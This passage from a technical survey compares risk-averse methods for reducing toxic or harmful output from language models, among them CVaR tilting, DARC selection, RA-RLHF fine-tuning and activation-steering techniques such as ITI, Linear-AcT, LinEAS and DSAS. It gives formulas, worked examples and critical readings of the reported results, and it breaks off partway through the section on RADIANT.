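CVaR of L + (1/κ) × KL(p′ ‖ p).

The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula replaces CVaR with the minimum over q of q + E[(L−q)₊]/(1−β). For a fixed q, what remains is an average plus a charge for divergence. This is the problem that the tilt solves, with −(L−q)₊/(1−β) as the score. The solution is therefore

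p′(y) ∝ p(y) × exp( −κ(L(y)−q)₊ / (1−β) ).

For every response with a loss below q, the exponential equals 1. These responses keep their relative probabilities, and each gains slightly when the distribution is rescaled. Above q, the probability falls exponentially with the excess loss. Substituting the solution back leaves one number to choose, the q that minimises

G(q) = q − (1/κ) × log E[ exp( −κ(L−q)₊ / (1−β) ) ],

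where the average is over the base model's responses.

The following invented example compares the CVaR tilt with an ordinary tilt on the loss, both with a divergence of 0.028. The CVaR tilt uses β = 0.95 and κ = 0.2, for which the best q is 0.10.

| Response | Loss | Base model | Ordinary tilt | CVaR tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 0.02 | 0.600 | 0.674 | 0.626 |
| Blunt | 0.10 | 0.350 | 0.313 | 0.365 |
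| Insulting | 0.50 | 0.040 | 0.0114 | 0.0084 |
| Vicious | 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 |
| Mean loss | | 0.076 | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| CVaR at 0.95 | | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

The ordinary tilt achieves lower mean toxicity, partly by replacing blunt responses with polite ones. The CVaR tilt keeps the odds between blunt and polite responses at 12 to 7 and removes more of the insults. It suits a designer who wants to stop abuse without changing the tone of other responses.

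However, q is the VaR of the new distribution, not the base model's. Once the tilt has removed the insults, the blunt responses become the worst 5%. In the example, when κ exceeds about 5.7, the best q drops from 0.10 to 0.02 and the tilt removes nearly all the blunt responses too. A strong CVaR tilt can therefore suppress text that nobody considered part of the tail.

The two candidate thresholds also make q harder to find. At κ = 3, G has one low point of 0.117 at q = 0.10 and another of 0.189 at q = 0.02, so a search that only moves downhill can stop at the higher one. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (Liang and Yu, October 2026) proves that this can happen in general. It sets out the same construction for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many steps. Its objective is a weighted average of the mean and CVaR,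 and the tilt above is the special case with no weight on the mean.

Liang and Yu guarantee a single minimum by adding a penalty proportional to the squared distance between q and an initial guess. The penalty's strength must exceed κ/(4(1−β)²), which is 20 in the example. At that strength, a guess that is off by 0.1 would add 0.1 to an objective whose minimum is 0.31, so a poor guess could shift the answer considerably. For a language model that samples whole responses, it is simpler to try a few hundred values of q, since all of them can use the same scored samples.

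Liang and Yu also apply the construction step by step, weighting the candidates at each denoising step by the average of the exponential over everything the base model might go on to produce. For text, the corresponding weight for a next token would be the average over its continuations, which is as hard to calculate as V. In tests with the image generator Stable Diffusion, they report better tail results than methods that optimise the mean, with a competitive average. These tests scored images on how compressible or attractive they were, so they don't show how well the method would work for toxic text.

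At β = 0.95, the formula multiplies the excess loss by 20, which also magnifies the scorer's errors in the tail. An estimate of q for each prompt would be very rough, because 16 samples for one prompt contain, on average, fewer than one response from the worst 5%.

### When raters disagree

A response can also have a tail of its own if people disagree about it. DARC, the method of Zou and colleagues, chooses among complete responses using several ratings R of each. It picks the response with the highest

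−(1/b) × log( average of exp(−bR) ),

where b sets the aversion to risk. (Their paper calls it β, but it is not a tail level.) For small b this is roughly the mean minus b/2 times the variance. It is also the lowest average rating that an opponent could achieve by giving more weight to the unhappy raters, if the opponent had to pay 1/b times the KL divergence for doing so.

One example is a question about whether the ATF, the US agency that regulates firearms, violates Americans' rights. Plain best-of-N chose a response that attacked the agency as unconstitutional. Five raters gave it 9, 1, 6, 5 and 4, a mean of 5.0, and the formula with b = 1 gives it a value of 2.5. DARC chose a calm legal summary that received 7, 8, 8, 6 and 7, a mean of 7.2 and a value of 6.9.

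With five ratings and b = 1, DARC's value for a response is at most log 5, or 1.6 points, above its lowest rating. On a ten-point scale, this is quite close to judging each response by its lowest rating alone. CVaR selection, which picks the response whose lowest ratings have the highest average, does exactly that if the tail contains only one rater. Suppose one response receives four 9s and a 3, and another receives five 4s. At β = 0.8, CVaR selection scores them 3 and 4 and picks the second, while DARC scores them 4.6 and 4 and picks the first. Zou and colleagues define CVaR selection as a baseline but omit it from their main result tables, so the tables do not show which rule people would prefer.

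They do report CVaR for their results. The last column below is the average rating on the worst 10% of prompts (β = 0.9), where higher is better. DARC-ε is a variant that returns the response with the least disagreement among those within 0.25 of the best value.

| Selection rule | Average human rating | Spread between raters | Worst 10% of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 7.56 | 0.67 | 6.73 |
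| HedgeTune | 7.79 | 0.63 | 7.12 |
| Regularised best-of-N | 7.71 | 0.62 | 7.26 |
| DARC | 7.84 | 0.60 | 7.36 |
| DARC-ε | 8.08 | 0.55 | 7.62 |

Average quality did not fall according to human raters, but with DARC-ε the reward model's average score for Llama fell slightly, from 4.53 to 4.46 on MT-Bench and from 4.52 to 4.38 on AlpacaEval, another set of open-ended questions. A rule that trades some of the average for less disagreement should not raise the average if the scores it uses are accurate, so the higher human ratings suggest that the scores were noisy or biased. Zou and colleagues similarly argue that it is prudent to avoid controversial responses because their quality is harder to establish from a few ratings.

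The size of the gain is uncertain. The table implies 0.52 points for DARC-ε, but an appendix gives 0.13 for what appears to be the same comparison. The claim that DARC helps most with controversial prompts should also be treated with caution. When Zou and colleagues sorted prompts by how much raters disagreed about the best-of-N response, the gain rose from 0.13 points in the lowest fifth to 1.04 in the highest. But one unusually harsh rater both increases disagreement and lowers that response's average score, so the highest fifth would show some improvement even if DARC picked its responses at random.

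Deployed systems rarely have five human ratings for every candidate. DARC instead rewrites each response several times without changing its meaning, scores every version and uses the spread of the scores as a proxy for human disagreement. The spread had a rank correlation of 0.65 with human disagreement, or 0.41 after controlling for length and average score. Eight rewrites added about 2% to the response time. This proxy seems weak for toxicity, because a scorer that misses a slur would probably give every version the same low toxicity score.

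### Protecting the worst-served objective

Designers usually want a response to meet several objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, but in a weighted average a high score on one can hide a low score on another. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice of weights as a game. One player picks the output distribution to maximise the weighted average of the objectives, minus a penalty for KL divergence. The other picks the weights to minimise that average, which puts weight on whichever objective is doing worst.

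For any given weights, the best distribution is a tilt on the weighted average of the objectives. Substituting this distribution back leaves a convex problem in the weights alone, which is small because there are few objectives. The software samples 16 candidate blocks of 16 tokens each, estimates each block's value for every objective, adjusts the weights over several steps and keeps the block with the highest weighted value. It then does the same for the next block.

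Suppose three blocks have these values for harmlessness and helpfulness: A has 0.9 and 0.2, B has 0.2 and 1.0, and C has 0.59 for both. Equal weights give A, B and C scores of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.59, so B scores highest despite its low harmlessness. Raising the weight on harmlessness to 0.53 changes the scores to 0.57, 0.58 and 0.59, and C scores highest. But if C had only 0.57 for both, choosing A 53% of the time and B otherwise would average about 0.573 on each objective, and that mixture would be the exact solution for a large κ. Because the method protects the worst objective only on average, it does not protect against the worst response or limit the tail of the harm score.

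Son and colleagues tested it on gemma-2-2b-it, a small Google model, with prompts from the HH dataset. For each prompt, GPT-4o scored helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and a method won if the lower of its two scores was higher than the base model's lower score.

| Method | Wins against the base model | Seconds per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Robust decoding | 59.1% | 3.28 |
| Model trained on the robust responses | 57.9% | 0.32 |
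| Equal weights, same block method | 57.6% | 3.14 |
| Retraining with equal weights (GRPO) | 54.6% | 0.32 |

Most of the improvement comes from the block method, since equal weights do nearly as well. With about 1,000 prompts, the standard error of each percentage is about 1.5 points, as large as the advantage over equal weights. The divergence is also substantial. Best-of-16 adds at most 1.84 per block, so about 15 blocks give the limit of 27.7 that Son and colleagues report.

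The difference between the methods is clearer with five objectives. On the UltraFeedback dataset, equal weights improved the other four objectives but reduced safety, whereas robust decoding raised safety above the base model's level. Son and colleagues describe the loss on the other objectives as small. Robust decoding still beat equal weights with up to ten objectives, but both methods' lowest scores fell as the number of objectives grew.

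They also report that a small κ makes the weights nearly equal. In the exact game, a small κ should instead put all the weight on the worst objective, because the output distribution can hardly move and that objective stays the worst. The mismatch probably arises because the software starts with equal weights and takes a limited number of steps, which are smaller when κ is small. It may therefore stop well before it reaches the solution that the theory describes.

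### Training on the worst responses

All these methods require extra samples or scores every time someone uses the model, whereas retraining is done once. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a model's weights to raise the average score from a reward model, with a penalty for KL divergence from the starting model. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) introduces RA-RLHF, a variant that generates a batch of 128 responses, scores them and updates the model using only the lowest-scoring ones.

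If training used only bad responses from the start, the model would have few good ones to learn from. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore begin with a model already trained on positive or harmless text, use the whole batch for the first 30 rounds, and then gradually shrink the selected share. The final share was 40% (β = 0.6) for film reviews, where the aim was positive sentiment, and 20% (β = 0.8) for Wikipedia comments from Jigsaw's competition. The 20% share leaves 26 responses per batch, while β = 0.99 would leave only two.

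The next table shows results for the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters. Higher scores mean more positive or less toxic text. "Hard prompts" are prompts with low scores.

| Test | GPT-2 | RLHF | RA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, hard prompts | −2.61 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Jigsaw comments, hard prompts | 0.35 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, hard prompts | 1.66 | 2.56 | 2.83 |
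| RealToxicityPrompts, all prompts | 3.58 | 4.29 | 4.58 |

Average quality rose along with the results on hard prompts, at least by the score used in training. The same happened with GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. Its average score for film reviews was 1.24 with RA-RLHF and 1.01 with RLHF, and its score on hard prompts was −1.11 with RA-RLHF and −1.51 with RLHF. Each average over all prompts comes from a single training run.

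Perplexity rose by 4 to 7% compared with RLHF. Unlike most studies of toxicity, Chaudhary and colleagues measure perplexity by how poorly the trained model predicts a fixed set of harmless human texts. The increase therefore means that the model predicts ordinary text less well, not necessarily that it writes less fluently. Stricter levels raised perplexity further. On film reviews, moving β from 0.6 to 0.8 raised perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6 and the average score from 1.57 to 1.76.

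Surprisingly, training on the worst responses beat RLHF at RLHF's own objective. The KL penalty may partly explain this. Both methods adjusted the penalty to aim for the same divergence from the starting model, but RA-RLHF measured divergence only on the selected responses, so it may have moved further from that model overall. RLHF with a smaller penalty might have done as well.

The tests also do not measure the worst outcomes, which the method optimises. The average over hard prompts can improve while a few responses to them remain highly toxic, and ordinary prompts can produce highly toxic responses too. DExperts did poorly in the same tests, scoring 1.59 on the hard RealToxicityPrompts, slightly worse than unmodified GPT-2. But Chaudhary and colleagues replaced its expert trained on harmless comments with unmodified GPT-2, which probably weakened it.

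### A risk level that users can change

RA-RLHF fixes β during training, so a service that wants a strict model for medical advice and a looser one for fiction has to train two. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, from September 2026, trains one model that takes the risk level as an input. For each prompt, training draws a risk level at random, samples several responses and improves their CVaR at that level. A second network learns the threshold q for each prompt and level, so that the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula can be used instead of sorting the responses.

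The researchers tried three ways of telling the model which level to use, and writing it into the prompt worked worst. The method they adopted adds five sets of adjustments to the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. A small network computes how to mix these sets for the requested level. The method increased the number of parameters by about 1% and training time by 8%.

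They trained Pythia-70M, a very small model, at β = 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and tested it at the levels in between. The table gives the average harmlessness score on the Safe-RLHF dataset over the worst responses at each level. Most standard deviations are about 0.2.

| Model | β = 0.8 | β = 0.6 | β = 0.4 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −2.83 | −2.66 | −2.60 | −2.38 |
| RA-RLHF trained at 0.9 | 8.48 | 8.68 | 9.06 | 9.14 |
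| RA-RLHF trained at 0.1 | 5.57 | 6.62 | 7.55 | 8.74 |
| Separate RA-RLHF model for each level | 8.58 | 8.73 | 9.10 | 9.21 |
| Risk-conditioned model | 8.54 | 8.71 | 9.08 | 9.19 |

A single adjustable model thus nearly matches four separate ones. Another language model, Gemma 4 31B, rated the separate models' responses as better in 52 to 56% of comparisons.

But the model trained only at the strictest level, 0.9, does nearly as well at every level. Even at β = 0.2, where CVaR covers 80% of responses and is close to an ordinary average, it scores 9.14, well above the 8.74 of the model trained at β = 0.1. The results on RealToxicityPrompts are similar. On these two datasets, a user would lose almost nothing by always using the strictest setting. The looser settings seemed useful only on film reviews, where the score was 0.90 at β = 0.2 compared with 0.79 for the strictest model, though the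 standard deviations were 0.20 or more.

The argument for making strictness adjustable is that a stricter model is less helpful or less varied. The main experiments don't measure helpfulness or variety, and they don't report average quality separately. The closest evidence is the figures at β = 0.2, which show no loss from training on the worst outcomes.

The tests also barely cover rare harms. On RealToxicityPrompts, the base model's average toxicity was 0.46 over the worst 20% of responses and 0.40 over the worst 80%, so the most toxic responses were only slightly worse than the larger group. Success on these tests is weak evidence that a method would work on a model whose responses are almost all harmless but occasionally very toxic.

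## Editing the distribution of internal activations

Activation steering changes the intermediate values a model uses to compute next-token probabilities. It requires no retraining and usually no extra samples, so it can take much less compute than the methods in the preceding section.

A language model first looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. Its layers then turn these embeddings into activations. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations per token in each layer. Within a layer, attention heads gather information from earlier tokens, and each head outputs a shorter list of activations. Models of this size typically have 32 layers with 32 heads each.

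An edit's effect is easy to calculate only at the end of the network, where the logit of a token z is w_z · h. Here h is the final list of activations, w_z is a fixed list of weights for that token, and the dot means multiplying the lists number by number and adding the products. Adding a vector d to h raises the logit by w_z · d, which multiplies the token's probability by exp(w_z · d) before renormalisation. This tilts the token distribution by scores that are the same in every context. An edit in an earlier layer passes through the remaining layers, which are nonlinear, so its effect on the logit of "idiot" can differ between an insult and a sentence condemning the insult.

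### Adding a fixed vector

*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) introduced the method known as ITI to make models more truthful. It uses questions with answers labelled true or false to find a direction in the activations associated with true statements, then shifts the activations in that direction during generation. To choose where to act, ITI trains a linear probe on each attention head and keeps the heads whose probes are most accurate. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, apply the same method to toxicity. For each chosen head with activations z, the edit is

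z ← z + α × σ × v,

where v is the head's average activation on non-toxic text minus its average on toxic text, σ is the standard deviation of its activations along that direction, and α sets the strength.

*Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) justifies using a difference in means. It proves that, among all edits that give toxic text the same average activations as harmless text, shifting the activations of toxic text by the difference in means changes them least. The average squared change equals the square of the average change plus the variance of the change. Matching the averages fixes the first term, and a constant shift makes the second zero. The paper also argues against erasing all information about toxicity from the activations, because a model that can no longer distinguish toxic text from harmless text might write more toxic text.

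However, distributions with equal means can still differ. Suppose that one activation has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 in toxic text, and a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 in harmless text. Adding the difference in means, −3, to the toxic activations gives them the harmless mean but leaves their standard deviation at 2. If both distributions are normal, about 13% of the shifted activations are more than three harmless standard deviations from the harmless mean, compared with 0.3% of harmless activations. The later layers rarely received such values in training, so their output may be poor. The same shift does even more damage to harmless text because it moves the mean from 1 to −2.

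### Matching the whole distribution

Singh and colleagues' second method, MiMiC, matches covariances as well as means. The covariances describe how widely each activation varies and how the activations vary together. If toxic text has mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and harmless text has μ′ and Σ′, the smallest edit that matches both is

h ← Wh + b, with W = Σ^(−1/2) (Σ^(1/2) Σ′ Σ^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ^(−1/2) and b = μ′ − Wμ.

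For a single activation, W is just the ratio of the standard deviations, σ′/σ. In the example, the map is 0.5h − 1.

When both distributions are normal, this also solves a problem in optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another with the least total movement. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) points out that a constant shift is the solution only if the covariances are equal.

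A covariance matrix for 4,096 activations has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and MiMiC's formula requires more than 4,096 examples to estimate it. Linear-AcT, which Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, needs only a few hundred because it treats each activation separately. In one dimension, optimal transport pairs values by rank, matching the lowest toxic value with the lowest harmless value and so on. Linear-AcT sorts the toxic and harmless values of each activation and fits a straight line through the pairs. For normal distributions, this gives the same map as MiMiC's formula for one activation, apart from sampling error.

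A strength λ between 0 and 1 sets how far each activation moves:

new a = (1 − λ) × a + λ × T(a),

where T is the fitted map. The table applies the rules to the invented activation.

| Original activation | Constant shift | Transport, λ = 1 | Transport, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (low for toxic text) | −3 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 4 (average for toxic text) | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 8 (high for toxic text) | 5 | 3 | 5.5 |
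| 1 (average for harmless text) | −2 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

Full transport moves a value two standard deviations from the toxic mean to two standard deviations from the harmless mean. At half strength, the new mean and standard deviation are halfway between the old and target values. But the last row shows that transport also changes the activations of harmless text, because the map is applied to every input as if it were toxic. In MiMiC's theory, the map applies only to toxic text, which avoids this problem but requires a way to recognise toxic text.

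Linear-AcT can miss correlations between activations because it treats each one separately. If two activations rose together only in toxic text, but each had the same mean and spread in toxic and non-toxic text, Linear-AcT would change neither. MiMiC would remove the correlation. *MidSteer* (2026) instead aims to find a map that switches one concept for another while changing everything unrelated to the concept as little as possible.

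None of these maps limits the tail of the harm score, because they match distributions of activations rather than harm. To avoid unpredictable results, Linear-AcT edits an activation only if it lies within the range seen in the toxic examples, so it leaves some extreme activations unchanged. If that range were 0 to 8, an activation of 7.9 would become 2.95, while one of 8.1 would not change.

### Does matching the spread help?

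Rodríguez and colleagues confirmed that the standard deviations of Gemma2-2B's activations differ between toxic and non-toxic text. They then generated continuations for 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and used an open classifier to measure the share that were toxic. In the table, Mean-AcT adds a constant shift equal to the difference in means. Perplexity measures how well the edited model predicts a fixed set of Wikipedia sentences, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

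| Model and method | Strength | Toxic | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B alone | – | 4.17% | 13.98 | 53.1% |
| ITI | 8 | 0.74% | 14.90 | 52.6% |
| Mean-AcT | 1 | 0.54% | 14.21 | 51.6% |
| Linear-AcT | 1 | 0.56% | 14.79 | 51.3% |
| Llama3-8B alone | – | 5.80% | 9.06 | 65.3% |
| ITI | 3 | 1.60% | 9.48 | 64.7% |
| Mean-AcT | 1 | 1.38% | 9.56 | 64.7% |
| Linear-AcT | 1 | 1.35% | 9.56 | 64.5% |

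Linear-AcT reduced toxicity only as much as Mean-AcT, and it raised perplexity more on Gemma. Keeping activations within their normal range is sound in theory, but it made no visible difference in these toxicity tests. Linear-AcT was slightly better than Mean-AcT at making models truthful. It was also easier to tune for making a model write about a chosen subject, such as football. It worked best at a strength of about 1, as the theory predicts, whereas Mean-AcT needed about 2.5.

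The size of the improvement depends on the judge. According to the classifier, Linear-AcT cut the toxic share of Gemma's continuations by a factor of 7.5, to 0.56%. When Llama3-8B-instruct judged them, the share fell by a factor of 3.2, from 13.4% to 4.1%. The classifier's 0.56% is also only about six toxic continuations in each run, too few to show much about how bad the remaining ones are.

### Training the maps together

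An edit in one layer changes the input to all later layers. Linear-AcT accounts for this by fitting the first layer's map, running the model again with that map in place, fitting the second, and so on. But it still fits the first map without considering how that map affects later layers.

LinEAS fits all the maps at once. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, give every activation a scale and a shift, then run toxic sentences through the edited model and harmless sentences through the original. For each activation, they sort the n values from each group and compute

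(1/n) × Σ (u₍ᵢ₎ − v₍ᵢ₎)²,

where u₍ᵢ₎ and v₍ᵢ₎ are the values of rank i in the two groups. The training loss adds this up over all activations and layers. Gradients flow back through the frozen model, so an early map can adjust to what happens later. An optional penalty pushes scales towards 1 and shifts towards 0, which leaves most activations unedited. With this penalty, LinEAS improved on ITI and Linear-AcT while editing 100 to 1,000 times fewer activations.

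LinEAS reduced the toxicity of Gemma2-2B's output by a factor of 5.5 after training on 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. On that model and Qwen-1.5B, it matched or beat reinforcement learning that used the same classifier for its reward as the test used to measure toxicity. This is a strong result for so little data, though reinforcement learning normally uses far more than 32 examples. Instructing the models to continue "in a non-toxic way" raised toxicity.

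### Editing only when necessary

All the methods tested so far edit harmless text as well as toxic text. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the damage with an invented task, steering a model away from bananas. Given the opening of an unrelated fairy tale about an old man and his sons, the steered model continued with a remark about programming.

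Their method, DSAS, adds a gate to each layer. If t is a token's list of activations and T is any steering map, the edited activations are

(1 − g(t)) × t + g(t) × T(t), with g(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ · t + b))).

The gate g is a logistic classifier that estimates the probability that the activations come from toxic text. If T is the constant shift of −3, a harmless token with g = 0.05 moves by 0.15, while a toxic token with g = 0.9 moves by 2.7. With the gate, the model continued the fairy tale with an old man who had many children.

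Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues train each gate on 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. Since a classifier with thousands of inputs could separate so few examples by chance, they first reduce the activations to the five directions in which the examples vary most. They average the activations over each sentence, because nobody has labelled which tokens make a sentence toxic.

Penalising a detector's misses more than its false alarms would make the gate risk-aware in one sense. In experiments, changing these penalties generally gave worse results than adjusting the overall strength of the edit.

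The next table shows the toxicity of completions for 2,546 prompts designed to provoke toxic text. For each method, the researchers chose the strength that gave the least toxicity without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering MMLU by more than 3%. CAA adds a difference in means, much like Mean-AcT. CAST is an earlier method that switches steering fully on or off.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | Gemma 2 (2B) | Qwen 2.5 (7B) |
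|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| CAST | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| CAA | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |
| ITI | 16.5% | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| ITI with DSAS | 11.8% | 3.2% | 13.8% |
| LinEAS | 9.8% | 6.5% | 15.6% |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 4.0% | 2.3% | 12.8% |

The gate helped every method on every model. Gemma's lowest toxicity in the table was 2.3%, but its perplexity rose from 14.81 to 15.48 and its MMLU score fell from 53.1% to 51.6%. Training the gates and LinEAS maps together reduced Gemma's toxicity to 0.9%, but barely improved on plain LinEAS for the larger Qwen model. On that model, CAST beat two of the three gated methods with no loss on MMLU.

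Plain CAA did better than LinEAS on two of the three models, so a simple vector at a well-chosen strength can compete with maps trained across all layers. But the comparison may be unfair to LinEAS, because it edited the attention outputs here and worked best on normalisation layers in its own paper.

The perplexity and MMLU results probably overstate how well the gate works. Wikipedia sentences and exam questions look very different from provocative prompts, so almost no toxicity classifier would flag them. A gate that also reacted to harmless discussions of racism or sexuality could still do well on both tests.

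### One vector for each kind of toxicity

A single vector may also miss the less common kinds of toxicity. The Jigsaw comments often used for training include 8,449 obscene comments but only 478 threats. *DAPI* (Cho, Kim and Ko, 2025) therefore trains separate vectors for insults, identity-based hate, obscenity, threats and other toxicity. At each step, it subtracts the vector most similar to the current activations, or makes no edit if all the similarities are negative.

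On the 1,199 most provocative RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2 Large had an average toxicity of 0.415. A single vector lowered it to 0.224 and DAPI to 0.089. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was 18.77 for the base model, 20.11 with the single vector and 18.78 with DAPI. Diversity, measured by distinct word pairs, fell slightly with DAPI, from 0.926 to 0.910.

DAPI edits the final activations, so each vector tilts the output distribution using a fixed score for each token. Cho and colleagues looked up the tokens that each vector most resembles. For insults and obscenity, these were mainly swear words, but for identity-based hate they included "homosexuals", "gays" and "lesbians". GPT-2 uses its embeddings as output weights, so subtracting that vector makes the model less likely to mention these groups, even in a friendly sentence.

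### Choosing attention heads

ITI chooses heads whose activations predict toxicity, but such heads may not contribute to toxic output. CausalDetox instead chooses heads using the probability of necessity and sufficiency, which is the probability that the output would be toxic with a given feature and non-toxic without it. If 60% of outputs would be toxic with the feature and 20% without it, this probability is at least 40%.

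Nobody can observe the same output both with and without the feature, so Wang and colleagues use a lower bound they can estimate from labelled text. They fit a linear model that predicts toxicity from a head's activations and from general features of the text, such as topic and style, which a neural network infers from all the heads. A head scores highly if it adds a lot of variation in predicted toxicity beyond what the general features account for. The score is a statistical estimate, and Wang and colleagues do not claim to have fully identified causes.

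Removing the output of the 36 highest-scoring heads lowered Llama-3-8B's average toxicity from 0.250 to 0.209 on prompts from ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about social groups, and raised perplexity from 13.0 to 16.1. Removing the 36 heads with the most accurate probes lowered toxicity only to 0.239 and raised perplexity to 30.5. These results are better evidence of the heads' causal role than their scores are.

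With ITI's formula applied to the chosen heads, toxicity on the same prompts was 0.183 and perplexity was 13.0, compared with 0.208 and 19.4 for standard ITI. Across four models and three datasets, CausalDetox lowered toxicity more than ITI every time, but by at most 0.054, and some of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs.

The human ratings add little evidence. Two of the researchers rated 60 outputs from each method without knowing which method had produced them. Average toxicity was 0.240 for the base model, 0.203 for ITI and 0.184 for CausalDetox. The difference between ITI and CausalDetox amounts to about one output in 60.

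The effect of an overly strong edit is much clearer. These results are for ParaDetox, a dataset that pairs toxic sentences with polite rewrites. GPT-4o-mini rated fluency on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Model | Heads edited | α | Toxicity | Perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | none | – | 0.475 | 13.0 | 1.47 |
| Llama-3-8B | 36 | 5 | 0.364 | 13.4 | 1.37 |
| Llama-3-8B | 72 | 5 | 0.323 | 14.0 | 1.28 |
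| Llama-3-8B | 72 | 10 | 0.011 | 29.9 | 0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | none | – | 0.310 | 9.4 | 1.83 |
| Mistral-7B | 18 | 2 | 0.289 | 9.5 | 1.79 |
| Mistral-7B | 18 | 5 | 0.046 | 71.8 | 0.30 |

The text with the lowest toxicity scores is close to gibberish. Text quality can also degrade abruptly. On Mistral, raising α from 2 to 5 increased perplexity only from 9.5 to 10.5 with five heads, but it ruined the output with 18 heads.

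Even moderate edits impaired reasoning, so the chosen heads do more than produce toxic text. At the settings used for the main toxicity results, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 3.5 to 5.5 percentage points. Llama-3-8B, for example, fell from 51.4% to 46.7%.

Wang and colleagues also tried calculating a new vector for each prompt from the 256 most similar training examples. This lowered toxicity on ToxiGen from 0.183 to 0.173 but raised perplexity from 13.0 to 14.8. Both versions doubled the generation time, from 1.35 to about 2.7 seconds per prompt. The slowdown is probably due to the software, since adding a vector takes very little arithmetic. Linear-AcT adds no computation, because its map can be merged into the neighbouring layer's weights.

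### Changing the prompt's embeddings

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, change the embeddings of the prompt rather than the internal layers. Their method, TIDE, searches for small changes that lead to a less toxic continuation. It needs a scorer and the ability to run the model on altered embeddings, but no training data, probes or gradients from the model.

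Let X be the prompt's embeddings and Φ(X) the toxicity score of the resulting continuation. TIDE adds random noise U to the embeddings N times and estimates the gradient as

(1/N) × Σ [ (Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ ] × Uᵢ,

where μ sets the size of the noise. If a random change raises toxicity, the estimate points in its direction, and TIDE moves the embeddings the opposite way. Eight random changes per step were enough for GPT-2 and Qwen3. The search stops when the score falls below 0.5, or after ten steps. The altered embeddings always remained closest to the original tokens, so the prompt still reads the same if one converts them back into text.

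The main tests used a temperature of 0.1. Temperature is a number that divides the logits before sampling, so low values exaggerate the differences between tokens. A token twice as likely as another at temperature 1 becomes 1,024 (2¹⁰) times as likely at 0.1. Sampling is then almost greedy, so rare toxic outputs seldom appear. Saglam and Kalogerias therefore also tested at temperature 1, with 25 continuations per prompt, again on the 1,199 most provocative prompts. To reduce noise at temperature 1, they averaged the scores of eight continuations for each version of the embeddings.

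| Model and temperature | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, 0.1 | 0.591 → 0.156 | 63.9% → 0.3% | 4.13 → 5.53 |
| Qwen3-4B, 0.1 | 0.341 → 0.144 | 29.5% → 0.3% | 4.28 → 4.20 |
| GPT-2 Large, 1.0 | 0.912 → 0.324 | 99.1% → 0% | 7.66 → 13.98 |
| Qwen3-4B, 1.0 | 0.589 → 0.233 | 63.7% → 0% | 7.59 → 7.87 |

Each cell shows the values before and after the intervention. The results at temperature 0.1 use three continuations per prompt, so they are not directly comparable with those at temperature 1. The intervention reduced fluency slightly for Qwen3 but substantially for GPT-2, whose perplexity nearly doubled at temperature 1.

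TIDE has an advantage over competing methods because its search uses Perspective API, which is also used to evaluate the results. At temperature 1, a search on GPT-2 scores about 160 continuations on average. Best-of-N with the same scorer and number of samples would have been a fairer comparison, and might also have removed nearly all the toxic text.

Saglam and Kalogerias partly address this by grading the low-temperature outputs with Detoxify instead. They compare TIDE, at similar perplexity, with RAD, which uses a trained reward model to reweight next tokens. On GPT-2, TIDE's lead in expected maximum toxicity shrank from 0.053 under Perspective to 0.007 under Detoxify, so most of that lead seems to come from fitting Perspective's scores. On Qwen3, the lead grew slightly, from 0.131 under Perspective to 0.146 under Detoxify.

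The search took an average of 4.4 seconds per prompt on GPT-2 and 2.9 seconds on Qwen3, compared with about one second or less for RAD. Half the GPT-2 prompts took 1.6 seconds or less, but the most toxic ones took much longer.

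## RADIANT: detecting and correcting activations

A method that edits only suspicious activations needs a detector and a correction, which researchers usually design separately. *Risk-Aware Distributional Intervention Policies for Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) derives the correction from the detector. Its method, RADIANT, uses a probe to flag an activation, then looks for the smallest edit that would probably stop the probe from flagging it. The final version appeared in November 2025 as *Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations*. Most of the experiments concern truthfulness, and toxicity is one of several additional tests.

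### The detector

RADIANT trains one probe for each attention head. Llama-2, for example, has 32 layers of 32 heads, and each head outputs 128 activations. From a head's activations a, the probe calculates

score = θ · a + ϑ,

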